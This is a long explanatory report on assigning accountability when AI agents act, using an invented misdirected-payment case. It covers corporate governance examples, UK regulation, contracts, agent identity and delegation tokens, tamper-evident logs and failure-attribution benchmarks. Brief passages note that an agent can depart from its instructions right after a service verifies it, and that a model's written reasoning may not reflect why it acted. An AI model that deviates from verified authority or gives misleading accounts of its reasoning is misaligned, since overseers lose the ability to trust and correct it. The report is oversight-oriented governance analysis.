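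Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the largest total it may transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside these limits. A similar transfer limit in the invoice case would cap the day's losses, but it would not stop $48,000 from going to an outdated account, because the amount was correct.

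### Accepting the remaining risk

No set of limits removes every risk, so IMDA asks organisations to decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk. It does not specify who should make this decision. Whoever makes it needs an estimate of the likely losses and the authority to spend money on reducing them.

If one payment in 10,000 is misdirected, as assumed earlier, a deployer that makes 200 payments a day on 250 working days a year should expect about five errors a year, costing $240,000 in total. A finance director can compare this figure with the savings from using agents and the cost of better checks, but a clerk or a product engineer without a budget cannot.

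A deployer can accept a risk to its own money in this way, but it cannot accept one on behalf of its suppliers. A small supplier might miss payroll while waiting for $48,000. The finance director's decision should therefore include a plan for repaying suppliers quickly, whatever the deployer later recovers from others.

### How three companies divide the work

PwC Singapore's division of roles for its report-drafting agents is the most detailed among the framework's case studies. The use case owner confirms that the agents serve a legitimate business need and suit their purpose. The technology risk team advises on tools, models, access rights and data sources. A unit called AI Factory writes the prompts, chooses the model and installs safeguards. It also monitors the model for changes and manages updates, so that the staff who use the agents don't have to. Those staff check each draft for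 accuracy, completeness and consistency with PwC's methods.

This arrangement makes it easier to tell who is responsible for each error. AI Factory would have to explain why it had not noticed that a model update made the drafts worse, and a reviewer who passed on an invented figure would have to explain that mistake. However, the risk team only advises, and PwC does not describe what happens if the owner wants to go ahead against the team's advice.

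MSD, the pharmaceutical company known as Merck in the United States and Canada, has 75,000 employees and uses agents for work such as preparing clinical trial protocols. It could not give each agent the same scrutiny without either delaying simple tools or waving through dangerous ones. It therefore sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what they may do, what data they can use and how closely people oversee them. The level determines the review:

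| MSD's level of agency | Review |
|---|---|
| Lower | A quick, lightweight process |
| Middle | MSD's established AI impact assessment |
| Higher | Review by the company's systems architects, with testing where appropriate |
| Highest | Technical controls as well as monitoring, including software that enforces policy while the agent runs |

MSD is still installing the enforcement software and will not allow the higher levels of autonomy until it is in place.

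It also restricts agents built into other companies' products. By default, they can act only within the product they came with. According to MSD's account in the IMDA framework, a vendor will have tested its agents inside its own product, but perhaps not in combination with other companies' products. The invoice system is such a combination, because the vendor's agents take bank details from another company's database. Under MSD's rule, someone at the deployer would have had to approve that connection, and might have asked how often the tool provider checked its records.

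OCBC, a Singaporean bank, does not let its agents make any decisions, including whether to accept a customer or grant credit. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, has to establish where its customers' wealth came from. Agents read documents such as tax submissions, company reports and dividend statements, and draft a memo for staff. Each agent has a narrow task and starts only when a predefined process triggers it. People check the agents' work after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and again before the bank relies on the memo.

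This keeps accountability simple, because a human makes every decision that affects a customer. It works best if the reviewer checks the memo against the documents. A reviewer who reads only the memo could miss a dividend statement that the agent left out, and would then be answering for a decision that the agent largely shaped.

The companies supplied these descriptions themselves and reported no outcomes. PwC does not say how many errors its reviewers caught, MSD does not say whether its levels predicted which agents would cause trouble, and OCBC does not compare the new memos with the old ones. PwC's and OCBC's agents produce drafts, which a person can correct before anyone acts on them. The case studies are therefore useful examples of what large organisations find workable, but weak evidence about agents that send money.

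### Responsibility charts

Organisations can divide responsibility using a RACI chart, a management tool that long predates AI agents. The chart lists activities in rows and people in columns, and allows only one accountable person per row. This rule prevents the problem described in OpenAI's paper, where two parties could each leave an assessment to the other.

Such a chart is harder to draw up for agents because managers need to know the activities in advance. IMDA notes that agents' autonomy complicates assignments based on fixed workflows. If the planning agent created a helper to compare two bank records, the helper would not appear in the chart.

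A company can assign responsibility in a table with a row for each decision people make about its agents, rather than for each step the agents take. Nobody can list every helper that a planning agent might create, but one person can be accountable for whether it may create helpers and what those helpers can access.

The chart also does not show whether the accountable person can do anything about the matter, and this change does not fix that. A manager may learn that she was made accountable at a meeting she did not attend.

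### Senior managers in UK finance

British financial regulators have given this kind of assignment legal force. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, people in the top jobs at banks, insurers and other financial firms need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally. They can delegate, but must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to oversee the work.

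According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a breach of the rules. In 2023, for example, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed the outsourcing of its new computer platform to another company in its parent group. Many customers lost access to their accounts after the bank moved to the platform in 2018.

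According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA stated in November that a regulated firm and its senior management remain accountable for AI agents even if an outside company supplies the technology. The FCA also expects firms to establish how customers authorise transactions and whether those customers understand how much authority they have given an agent. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale.

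The regime has no senior role specifically for AI. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* reports that the regulators think the existing roles cover it. In a large bank, the duty would probably fall to the executive in charge of technology or the one in charge of risk, depending on what went wrong.

What counts as a reasonable step is harder to establish. The law firm HCR Law asks whether a senior manager needs to understand only the general idea of an AI tool or also its more complex features. A committee of MPs asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers should have. The FCA responded on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice, which LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) summarises. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify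 what the regulator expects.

Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led a review of AI in consumer finance, published in July. The law firm Slaughter and May quotes the review's conclusion that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound", but asks what happens once a human is no longer in the loop. Another firm, HSF Kramer, advises companies to keep monitoring results after launch and to retain evidence of the steps their senior managers took. A manager who approved an agent after a successful test in January and never checked it again would struggle to defend herself if its error rate had doubled by June.

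TheCityUK, an industry body, reports that its members also want clarity about how the rules apply when the supply chain includes companies the FCA doesn't regulate, particularly technology providers. The FCA can discipline a bank's executive but may have no power over the company that trained the model the bank uses.

Even so, the regime contains every part of accountability as Bovens defines it. A named person must explain her conduct to a regulator, which can judge it by a standard and penalise her. The company in the invoice case probably isn't a financial firm, so its named owner would answer only to her managers, who might have their own reasons for not asking about the clerk's workload.

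### Contracts and insurance

An internal chart determines which employee answers for a decision. Contracts with the vendor and the tool provider determine how much of the loss the deployer can pass on. IMDA advises organisations to clarify each side's obligations, especially on security, performance and data protection. It also advises them to ask suppliers what their agents can do, how the agents handle data and whether they log each use of a tool. If the answers are unsatisfactory, a deployer can choose another supplier, build its own agent or give the agent less to do.

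Software contracts often favour the vendor that wrote them. Vendors commonly disclaim any promise that the output will be accurate, make the customer responsible for checking it, and exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost business. They also commonly cap their total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A small customer may have to accept these terms or do without the product.

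Suppose that the deployer pays the vendor $2,000 a month and the tool provider $300 a month, and that both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. The deployer could recover at most $24,000 from the vendor and $3,600 from the tool provider. Even if it proved that both had broken their contracts, it would bear $20,400 of the $48,000 loss. If the contracts guaranteed neither accurate output nor up-to-date records, it might recover nothing. A cap can also apply to all claims in a year combined, in which case the deployer would bear the full loss from a second misdirected payment that year.

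A cap on the vendor's liability can be fair. A vendor that charges $2,000 a month would have to charge much more to insure every payment its customers make, and the deployer knows how large its payments are. But a low cap weakens the vendor's incentive to improve the approval screen, even though the vendor may be the only company that can. The deployer could instead negotiate a specific promise, for example that the screen will always show when someone last confirmed the bank details.

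Insurance may not cover the loss. A general liability policy typically covers injury and property damage, and a missed payment is neither. A crime policy covers theft and fraud, but nobody in the invoice case stole anything or deceived anyone. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If an insurer adds one, the deployer has to pay for harm that the policy might otherwise have covered, such as an injury caused by an agent's bad instructions.

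None of these documents limits the supplier's claim on the deployer. Someone at the deployer should therefore read the liability caps and the policy exclusions together before launch and work out how much the company would have to pay from its own funds.

### The invoice case, decision by decision

The table below shows how the deployer in the invented case could have assigned its main decisions. The job titles matter less than whether each person has the power to carry out the decisions assigned to them.

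| Decision | Owner | Power the owner needs | Record that would prove it was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose:** may agents pay suppliers? | Finance director | Refuse the project, or limit it to small payments | Dated approval that states the permitted uses, the expected losses and the risk accepted |
| **Permissions:** what can each agent reach and spend? | IT security manager | Remove access, and have the bank set a ceiling | Current list of permissions, and a test in which the bank refused a payment above the ceiling |
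| **Data source:** which bank details may agents use? | Procurement manager | Replace the tool provider, and block payments to unconfirmed accounts | Date on which each supplier last confirmed its account |
| **Approval rule:** which payments does a person check? | Accounts payable manager | Add reviewers, delay payments, and require changes to the screen | The rule, the daily requests per reviewer, and the results of planted errors |
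| **Monitoring:** are the agents working properly? | Head of payments | See every agent's logs, and demand explanations from the vendor | Dated reviews of sample payments, with the faults found and the repairs made |
| **Shutdown:** when should the agents stop? | Payments manager on duty | Stop the agents without asking anyone, and pay urgent invoices by hand | Date and result of the last drill |
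| **Compensation:** who repays an outsider, and from what money? | Chief financial officer | Pay at once, negotiate contracts and buy insurance | Liability caps, policy exclusions, a reserve, and the date of each repayment |

The direct cause of the misdirected payment was in the data source row. If the procurement manager had been accountable for that row, she would have had a reason to ask how the tool provider learned about new accounts. If she had also had the power to block payments to unconfirmed accounts, the $48,000 would not have been sent until someone called the supplier.

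An approval rule that sends the clerk only unusual payments could reduce the clerk's workload, but it would probably have missed the payment to the outdated account, because that account had probably received many payments before. A better rule would send the clerk every payment to an account that nobody had confirmed in the past six months. The accounts payable manager could adopt this rule only if the procurement manager recorded when each account was last confirmed, so the two managers would have to agree on it before launch.

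Anyone can sign a form stating that a company has tested its shutdown procedure. A drill record showing how long the drill took and which payments it interrupted is better evidence, because it is harder to produce without holding the drill. A clerk's signature alone is also very weak evidence that an approval rule works. A manager can test the rule by occasionally inserting a payment to a wrong account and counting how many the clerk catches.

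The clerk does not own any of these decisions, but would still answer for approving a payment without looking at it, provided there was enough time to look and the screen showed what mattered. The accounts payable manager would answer for whether those conditions held.

### Whether it is fair to name one owner

Someone also has to make sure the seven decisions fit together. The head of payments could be the named owner of the whole system, with the right to delay the launch until every row is complete. If a payment goes wrong, the supplier, the clerk and the vendor all know to call her. She cannot say the problem belongs to another department, and she can start an inquiry immediately.

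But a company can record her name as the owner without changing anything else. She might become the owner a week before launch, when other people have already chosen the database, she cannot hire another reviewer, and the vendor will not show her its logs. She could then neither prevent the failure that loses the $48,000 nor explain much about it, so the company would only have moved the moral crumple zone from the clerk to the clerk's boss.

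When companies choose an owner for their agents, they often have to trade authority against knowledge of the system. A senior executive can refuse a project or pay for more staff, but may know little about how the agents work. If the same executive owns 300 agents, reviewing each for an hour a month would be nearly two full-time jobs. A junior manager can follow one system closely, but may not be able to stop it. The UK regime favours senior owners, which is reasonable as long as they delegate the detailed work and check the results. A company that prefers a junior owner has to give them some of an executive's power, such as the right to switch the agents off and justify it afterwards.

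The owner also needs a way to object. Suppose the head of payments finds that a proper check takes six minutes. One clerk can then review 80 payments in an eight-hour day, so 200 payments a day need two and a half clerks. She asks the finance director for more reviewers or a lower limit on payments, and he refuses both. The company should record her request and his refusal, and he should then answer for errors that a rushed clerk misses. Otherwise the company could deny her the means to do the job and still punish her for doing it badly.

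To assign responsibility fairly, the company should also judge the owner afterwards by whether she took the steps one could reasonably expect from someone with her information and authority. If it punishes her for every loss, sensible people will decline the role, and whoever accepts it will have a strong reason to hide mistakes. Under a standard of reasonable steps, she might escape blame by filling in forms, but the company can reduce this risk by looking at the results of drills and planted errors, which are harder to fake than a checklist. Judging the owner leniently also costs the supplier nothing, because the deployer owes the $48,000 either way.

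Finally, the proposed owner should have to accept the role explicitly, after seeing the contracts, the test results and the other owners' records, and be free to refuse it. When she changes jobs, her successor should go through the same process. IMDA warns that agents can multiply without central management, and an agent can easily stay in use after its owner leaves the company. The deployer could require each owner's acceptance to be renewed every year, and suspend the agents' access to money if nobody renews it in time.

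## Linking an agent's actions to a person: identity, delegation records and logs

A company's head of payments can answer for a misdirected payment only if she can find out which agent made it and who authorised it. Many companies' records would not help her, because their agents have no separate identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software, and the rest let them use people's credentials.

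### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Suppose the agents in the invented invoice case share the finance department's single key to the bank. The bank's log would show that the finance department sent $48,000, but not whether an employee or one of three agents did it. A thief who copied the key would leave identical entries. The IT security manager could cancel the key, but this would also stop every other program that relied on it.

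If the payment agent used the clerk's login, the bank's log would name the clerk as the sender of every payment, including any that the agent sent without approval. South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, that services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. The clerk would then have little evidence to contest the log, and could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the agent's actions, just because of how the bank recorded them. The problem is hardest to fix for agents that operate a web browser, because they click the same buttons as a person.

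A company can instead give each agent its own cryptographic identity. The agent signs requests with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Under a standard called SPIFFE, software on the company's servers inspects a running program before issuing it a short-lived certificate. Each copy of an agent can have its own certificate, so the company can cancel one without affecting the others. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE and related standards in production.

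The certificate identifies a running program, but an investigator also needs to know which model the agent used, what instructions and tools it had, and whose authority it was acting under. For example, if the vendor had switched to a new model the night before the payment, the certificate alone might not show the change.

### A delegated action, step by step

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to record whose authority an agent is using. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. In the invoice case, their scheme might work like this:

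1. The finance employee signs in. The company's identity provider, which manages its logins, issues an ID token, a signed digital statement of who the employee is.
2. The company registers the planning agent with the same provider. The agent gets a token with its own identifier and, if the company wishes, a description of its abilities and limits.
3. The employee signs a delegation token that refers to both identities. It sets out the task, the spending limit and the expiry time, and where a service can check whether the employee has withdrawn the authority.
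4. The planning agent passes on less authority than it has. The retrieval agent gets a token that only lets it read the supplier database. The payment agent gets one for this week's invoices, up to $50,000 each.
5. The bank checks the signatures, the expiry time and the amount, and refuses the payment if anything fails.
6. The bank logs both the employee and the payment agent.

South's OpenID report recommends a token format that identifies the person in a "sub" (subject) field and the agent in an "act" (actor) field. If the agent used the person's login instead, the token would identify only the person.

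Granting limited authority is hard because a bank's software cannot enforce an instruction like "pay this week's invoices". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instruction into precise permissions, which the employee then reviews. They warn that the model may misread an ambiguous instruction, and that a long list of permissions is hard for a person to check. They therefore want ordinary software to enforce limits on which databases and accounts an agent can reach, with written instructions about the task serving only as extra guidance.

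Engineers can narrow a sub-agent's authority in two ways. The planning agent can ask a central server for a weaker token each time, which adds a delay but keeps control in one place. Or it can use a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the server. This is faster, but if the employee withdraws the authority at noon, the payment agent's token may still work at one o'clock. South's OpenID report suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token. If a token works for only one payment, the loss is limited to that payment even if the cancellation arrives late.

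These methods work best inside one company. According to Otsuka and colleagues, when a chain of agents extends into other companies, no production-ready standard lets every service in the chain trace the authority back to the person who first granted it.

### The record for the $48,000 payment

With delegation tokens and good logs, the deployer could assemble a record like the following one. All the details are invented.

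| Field | Entry | What the head of payments could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time and number | Tuesday, 14:32, payment 117 of 200 | Where to find related entries |
| Person ("sub") | Finance employee, signed in with a security key | Who set the goal |
| Agent ("act") | Payment agent, copy 3, with its software and model versions | Which copy acted, and whether anyone had recently updated it |
| Delegation chain | Employee, planning agent, payment agent | How the authority reached the payment agent |
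| Task and limit | Invoices due this week, at most $50,000 each | Whether the payment was within the agent's authority |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | Whether that authority was still valid |
| Payment details | Invoice number, supplier, account number, $48,000 | What the agent asked the bank to do |
| Source of account number | Supplier database, through the retrieval agent, with the date of last confirmation | Whether to question the tool provider |
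| Approval | Clerk's name, a saved copy of the screen, 40 seconds from opening to approval | Whether the clerk had a fair chance to catch the error |
| Bank's check | Signatures valid, amount within limit | Why the bank accepted the payment |
| Result | Bank's receipt | Where the money went |

Every authority check in this record succeeded, but the money still went to the wrong account. The useful entries are those on the source of the account number and on the approval. She can use them to identify the procurement manager, who chose the database, and the accounts payable manager, who set the clerk's workload. An ordinary access log would probably contain neither kind of entry.

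The tokens do not name the head of payments, because she did not grant this authority. The company needs a separate register that links each agent to its named owner. South's OpenID report describes a draft extension to SCIM, a standard that companies use to open and close employees' accounts. The extension would give each agent an entry with an owner. The deployer could then suspend an agent whose owner had left by closing its entry, which would remove the agent's access everywhere.

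A signed approval would help most in the variant of the invoice case in which the payment agent switches accounts after the clerk approves the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South's OpenID report describes, has a shopper sign an "intent mandate" for the general instruction and a "cart mandate" for the exact purchase. If the clerk signed the account number and the amount, the signature would not match the altered payment, and a bank that checked it would reject the transfer. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter protocol that treats human and AI delegates alike. Before each transaction, it checks the limits on that transaction and on total spending, and whether the evidence of authority is current. It then issues a credential that works only once. A deployer could sensibly demand equally current evidence for its suppliers' bank details.

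The deployer must also be able to show that nobody has edited the log, which is why the joint guidance recommends keeping it out of the agents' reach. Software can add a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later one to hide the edit. If the deployer sends the latest fingerprint to its auditor every day, even its administrators cannot change earlier days' entries without being detected.

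### Binding Agent ID

A signature proves that someone used a key, but that person may have stolen it. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to prove that the right person was operating the right program. They want outsiders to be able to verify which person or organisation is behind each consequential action.

In the main example, an agent buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. The buyer first stores a biometric template, such as one made from a face or fingerprint scan, in the agent's configuration, and the agent checks its operator against this template. The buyer then proves that they are a real person, without publishing a name, and registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Finally, the agent gives the merchant a zero-knowledge proof that the program now running is the one the buyer registered. A zero-knowledge proof is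 a mathematical proof that a statement is true that doesn't reveal the data behind it. A separate credential shows what the buyer has permitted.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that a merchant could verify a proof in milliseconds. The proof provides a stronger link than a delegation token, particularly between strangers, because the merchant can detect a substituted program as well as an unauthorised operator.

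Binding Agent ID suits a personal shopping agent better than the invoice system. A company's agents may run all night with nobody present to scan, and they have to keep working when an employee leaves. If a program sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, a proof about the program does not by itself establish which model answered. In the original invoice case, the registered agents ran as intended for the right employee, so Binding Agent ID would have correctly verified both the agents and the employee even though the payment was a mistake.

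### Turning records into shares of responsibility

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call for provenance, meaning a record of how each component and each party contributed to an outcome. They want people to be able to use this record to calculate how much responsibility each party bears.

They start with causation. A party's causal contribution is

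κ = Pr(harm as events unfolded) − Pr(harm without that party's relevant decisions).

Suppose an investigator puts the probability of the misdirected payment at 95% as things stood, and at 5% if the tool provider had updated its database. The tool provider's contribution is the difference, 0.90. Hu and colleagues make each party's share of responsibility proportional to its contribution, provided that a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen the harm. Otherwise, its share is zero. Any responsibility that individual parties do not bear goes to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed the gap but did not. Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem had no such provision for unassigned responsibility.

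The shares also depend on the kind of failing. Hu and colleagues list eight dimensions: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. Each party gets a score on each dimension, and its overall share is the weighted sum of its scores, with weights that add up to 1.

One example uses agents working in WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing. A monitoring program sorts the agents' behaviour into states and estimates the risk that the task will soon fail from each one. One warning state, a search query that doesn't fit the task, typically occurs a quarter of the way through and has a risk score of 0.510. Another, leaving the site to search on Google, occurs 40% of the way through and scores 0.434. A search that fits the task scores only 0.038.

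Hu and colleagues hold the author of a skill, an add-on that extends what an agent can do, responsible for the bad query on standards and practice, because the author did not specify where the agent should search. They hold the platform operator responsible for the detour to Google on regulation and professionalism, because it did not restrict navigation. In their view, the company that built the agent bears some responsibility on standards because it did not test the parts together, and the user bears almost no responsibility.

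They do not put numbers on these judgements. To illustrate the effect of doing so, suppose a panel scores the skill's author 0.5 on standards and 0.6 on practice, the platform operator 0.6 on regulation and 0.5 on professionalism, and the agent's vendor 0.3 on standards. All other scores are zero, and the panel gives weight only to these four dimensions. The scores are the same in every column below.

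| Party | All four weights 0.25 | Standards and practice 0.4 each, the others 0.1 | Regulation and professionalism 0.4 each, the others 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's author | 27.5% | 44% | 11% |
| Platform operator | 27.5% | 11% | 44% |
| Agent's vendor | 7.5% | 12% | 3% |
| Institutions | 37.5% | 33% | 42% |

Changing the weights alone moves the share assigned to the skill's author from 11% to 44%. People also have to choose the scores, decide what each party should have foreseen, and say what "without that party's decisions" would have meant. Hu and colleagues accept that these are human judgements and want the parties to record the weights before deployment. They argue that open disagreement about weights is better than value choices hidden in an opaque verdict. This is a good reason to write the weights down, but each party will still argue for the weights that favour it, and the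 outsider who may be harmed is unlikely to have a say in choosing them.

The monitor also does not measure causal contribution, which the formula requires. It identifies behaviour that tends to come before failure, but that behaviour may not cause the failure. For example, an agent might search Google because the task is already going wrong. To measure causal contribution, someone would have to change the suspected decision, rerun the task and compare the results. The monitor may well still help a company to stop a failing task early, since it beat random guessing on all four benchmarks that Hu and colleagues tried.

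The formula gives the wrong result when either of two lapses would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the tool provider's database and the deployer's backup list both contained the old account, and the agents would have used either source. Correcting one would have changed nothing, so under the formula each party's contribution is zero and institutions bear all the responsibility, though most people would blame both parties. The formula also does not determine how much responsibility institutions should bear in ordinary cases, because the parties' shares can be proportional to their causal contributions whether those shares add up to 30% or 100%.

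The cost of keeping such detailed records falls hardest on small companies. Hu and colleagues reply that a lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than this cost does. That may be true of hospitals and banks, but a company that uses an agent to sort its own meeting notes has less reason to pay for detailed records.

### Standards and products

Engineers have most of the parts they need for a system within one company, but those parts do not yet work together across companies. Otsuka and colleagues rate the technology for identifying a running program as ready for use, but consider OAuth 2.0 only a partial answer because it was designed for one person granting access to one application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect agents to tools, does not give each tool call a verifiable reference to the permission behind it, and its records are often scattered among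 the tools. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's identity and its delegation chain. Another draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers much of the same material, but its security section was still a placeholder when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

In the United States, NIST is trying to bring these efforts together. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper dated 5 February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues propose a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. They ask, among other questions, how agents differ from other software and what information an agent's identity should contain. NIST launched its wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to the National Law Review's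 *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also planned sessions to hear from the finance, health care and education sectors.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026) warned in its March submission that people expect more detailed results from identity systems than current ones can deliver. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) used the comments to describe weak practices in current deployments, most of them familiar from decades of managing ordinary logins. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers, and in October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). These publications are useful preparation, but they are not yet a finished standard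 for delegation between agents.

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for the *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, and found that most did not disclose by default, to users or to outsiders, that they were AI. For many business agents, the researchers could not tell from public documents whether anyone could monitor the individual steps of a task. Vendors may have improved their products since, and some may give customers unpublished information, but an outsider who receives a message or a payment from an agent has only what the agent discloses.

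### What a good record can leave out

A valid token proves that an agent had authority, but not that it used that authority well. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent can depart from its instructions right after a service verifies it. Services therefore need to check the content of important requests as well as the credentials. If the old account now belonged to someone else, a bank might have stopped the $48,000 payment by comparing the name on the account with the supplier's name.

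Logs can also have gaps that nobody notices. If the payment agent connects to the bank through a tool that uses its own key, the bank may record only the tool. If the supplier phoned the deployer about its new account, no software log will contain the call unless someone entered it. An investigator should compare the deployer's log with the bank's and the tool provider's, because an action missing from one may appear in another. Even with complete logs, finding the decisive error is difficult, and researchers have measured how often automated methods succeed.

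The model's written reasoning needs particular caution because it may not reflect why the agent acted. Suppose the payment agent wrote that it trusted the account because someone had recently confirmed it. The investigator can check whether the database contained a recent confirmation date, then run the agent again many times with the date removed or changed. If it nearly always pays the same account, the date probably did not matter. The reasoning is still worth keeping as a lead, but a company that relied on it as an explanation could correct the wrong fault.

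Detailed logs can also reveal sensitive information about people. The record above contains a supplier's bank details and shows that a clerk spent 40 seconds on a payment. That timing could help prove that the workload was unreasonable, or help a manager discipline the slowest clerk. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider that handles every login can track a person's agents across services and build a profile of that person. Storage is a smaller problem for the invoice system. If each payment generated 2 megabytes of logs, 200 payments a day for 250 days would produce about 100 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Agents that record video of a screen all day would need far more space.

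A deployer could keep the short record of each payment for as long as someone might bring a claim, and delete the full text of the agents' work after a few months unless there is a dispute. The drawback is that some errors might be discovered only after the deletion. Cryptographic methods can also let a company prove one fact from a record without disclosing the rest. For example, the deployer might show the unpaid supplier which account received the money and when someone last confirmed that account, while keeping its other suppliers' details private.

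## Experiments with agents: can a failure be traced?

Even with a complete log, someone has to find the step that went wrong. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying, from the transcript of a failed run, which agent caused the failure and at which step. If software could do this reliably, the head of payments in the invented invoice case could have an answer within minutes of the supplier's complaint.

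Most of the experiments use teams of agents that answer research questions or fix software bugs. A failure is usually a wrong answer, so nobody loses money, and the chain of events doesn't involve people such as a clerk or an unpaid supplier.

### What makes a step decisive

A transcript may contain a dozen mistakes, some of which another agent later corrects. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, give the usual way of picking out the one that mattered. Take the failed run, replace one agent's wrong action at step *t* with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and let the later steps respond to the change. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was decisive. If several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts:

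*d* = the smallest *t* at which a correction would turn the failure into a success.

The responsible agent is whichever one acted at step *d*. Researchers then score a tracing method in two ways:

agent accuracy = runs in which the method names the correct agent ÷ all runs tested

step accuracy = runs in which the method names the correct step ÷ all runs tested

Agent accuracy is much easier to achieve by luck than step accuracy. In a run with four equally active agents and 29 steps, a random guess has a 25% chance of naming the right agent and about a 3% chance of naming the right step. A method can also name the right agent based on the wrong action, because the same agent may have acted many times.

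### The first benchmark

Systematic testing began in 2025 with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the collection has two parts. One contains short runs, averaging 9 steps, by teams of agents that a program assembled. The other contains longer runs, averaging 29 steps, by Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which a lead agent directs several specialists.

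*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correct answers came from several human annotators, who read the logs independently and then settled their differences by discussion. They initially disagreed in about a fifth of cases.

The benchmark paper tests three ways of using a language model to find the decisive step. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names the step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and judges whether the decisive mistake has occurred yet. In binary search, it decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake and repeats this on that half until one step remains. A 29-step run needs about five decisions.

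None of these methods worked well. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes accuracy figures from the original study of 51% to 54% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, but only about 13% for identifying the step where that agent went wrong. Ma and colleagues put the leading models of the time below 10% for identifying the step.

Part of the problem was how researchers had posed the question. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the transcript and gave the model the guidance that the human annotators had received. These small changes raised the step accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 6% to 24% on the longer runs.

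### Results from 2026

Later researchers changed the records, the models and the scoring. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with much fuller records in a benchmark, TraceElephant. Zheng and colleagues tried newer models on Who&When. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to judge each of 289 runs and kept all three opinions.

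Guo and colleagues tested their tracing method, BLADE, on 1,228 runs from Who&When and its much larger successor, *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026). The successor contains 12,326 failures that researchers caused deliberately. To create each one, they replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that made the run fail, so they knew the decisive step without asking annotators.

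| Study | Failed runs | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, reading the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, also re-running parts of the task | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five commercial models | Who&When, short runs | 57.1–66.7% | 42.9–52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five commercial models | Who&When, long runs | 57.1–82.1% | 25.0–39.3% |
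| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, short runs | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, long runs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When Pro, average of three systems | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| In and colleagues | Three experts' opinions on each run | Not measured | Not measured |

The Who&When rows are roughly comparable because both teams used the same labels. However, Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, about half the benchmark. If so, each long run changes the score by 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little, but the improvement since 2025 is too large to dismiss as an effect of small test sets. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the figures may understate what is now possible.

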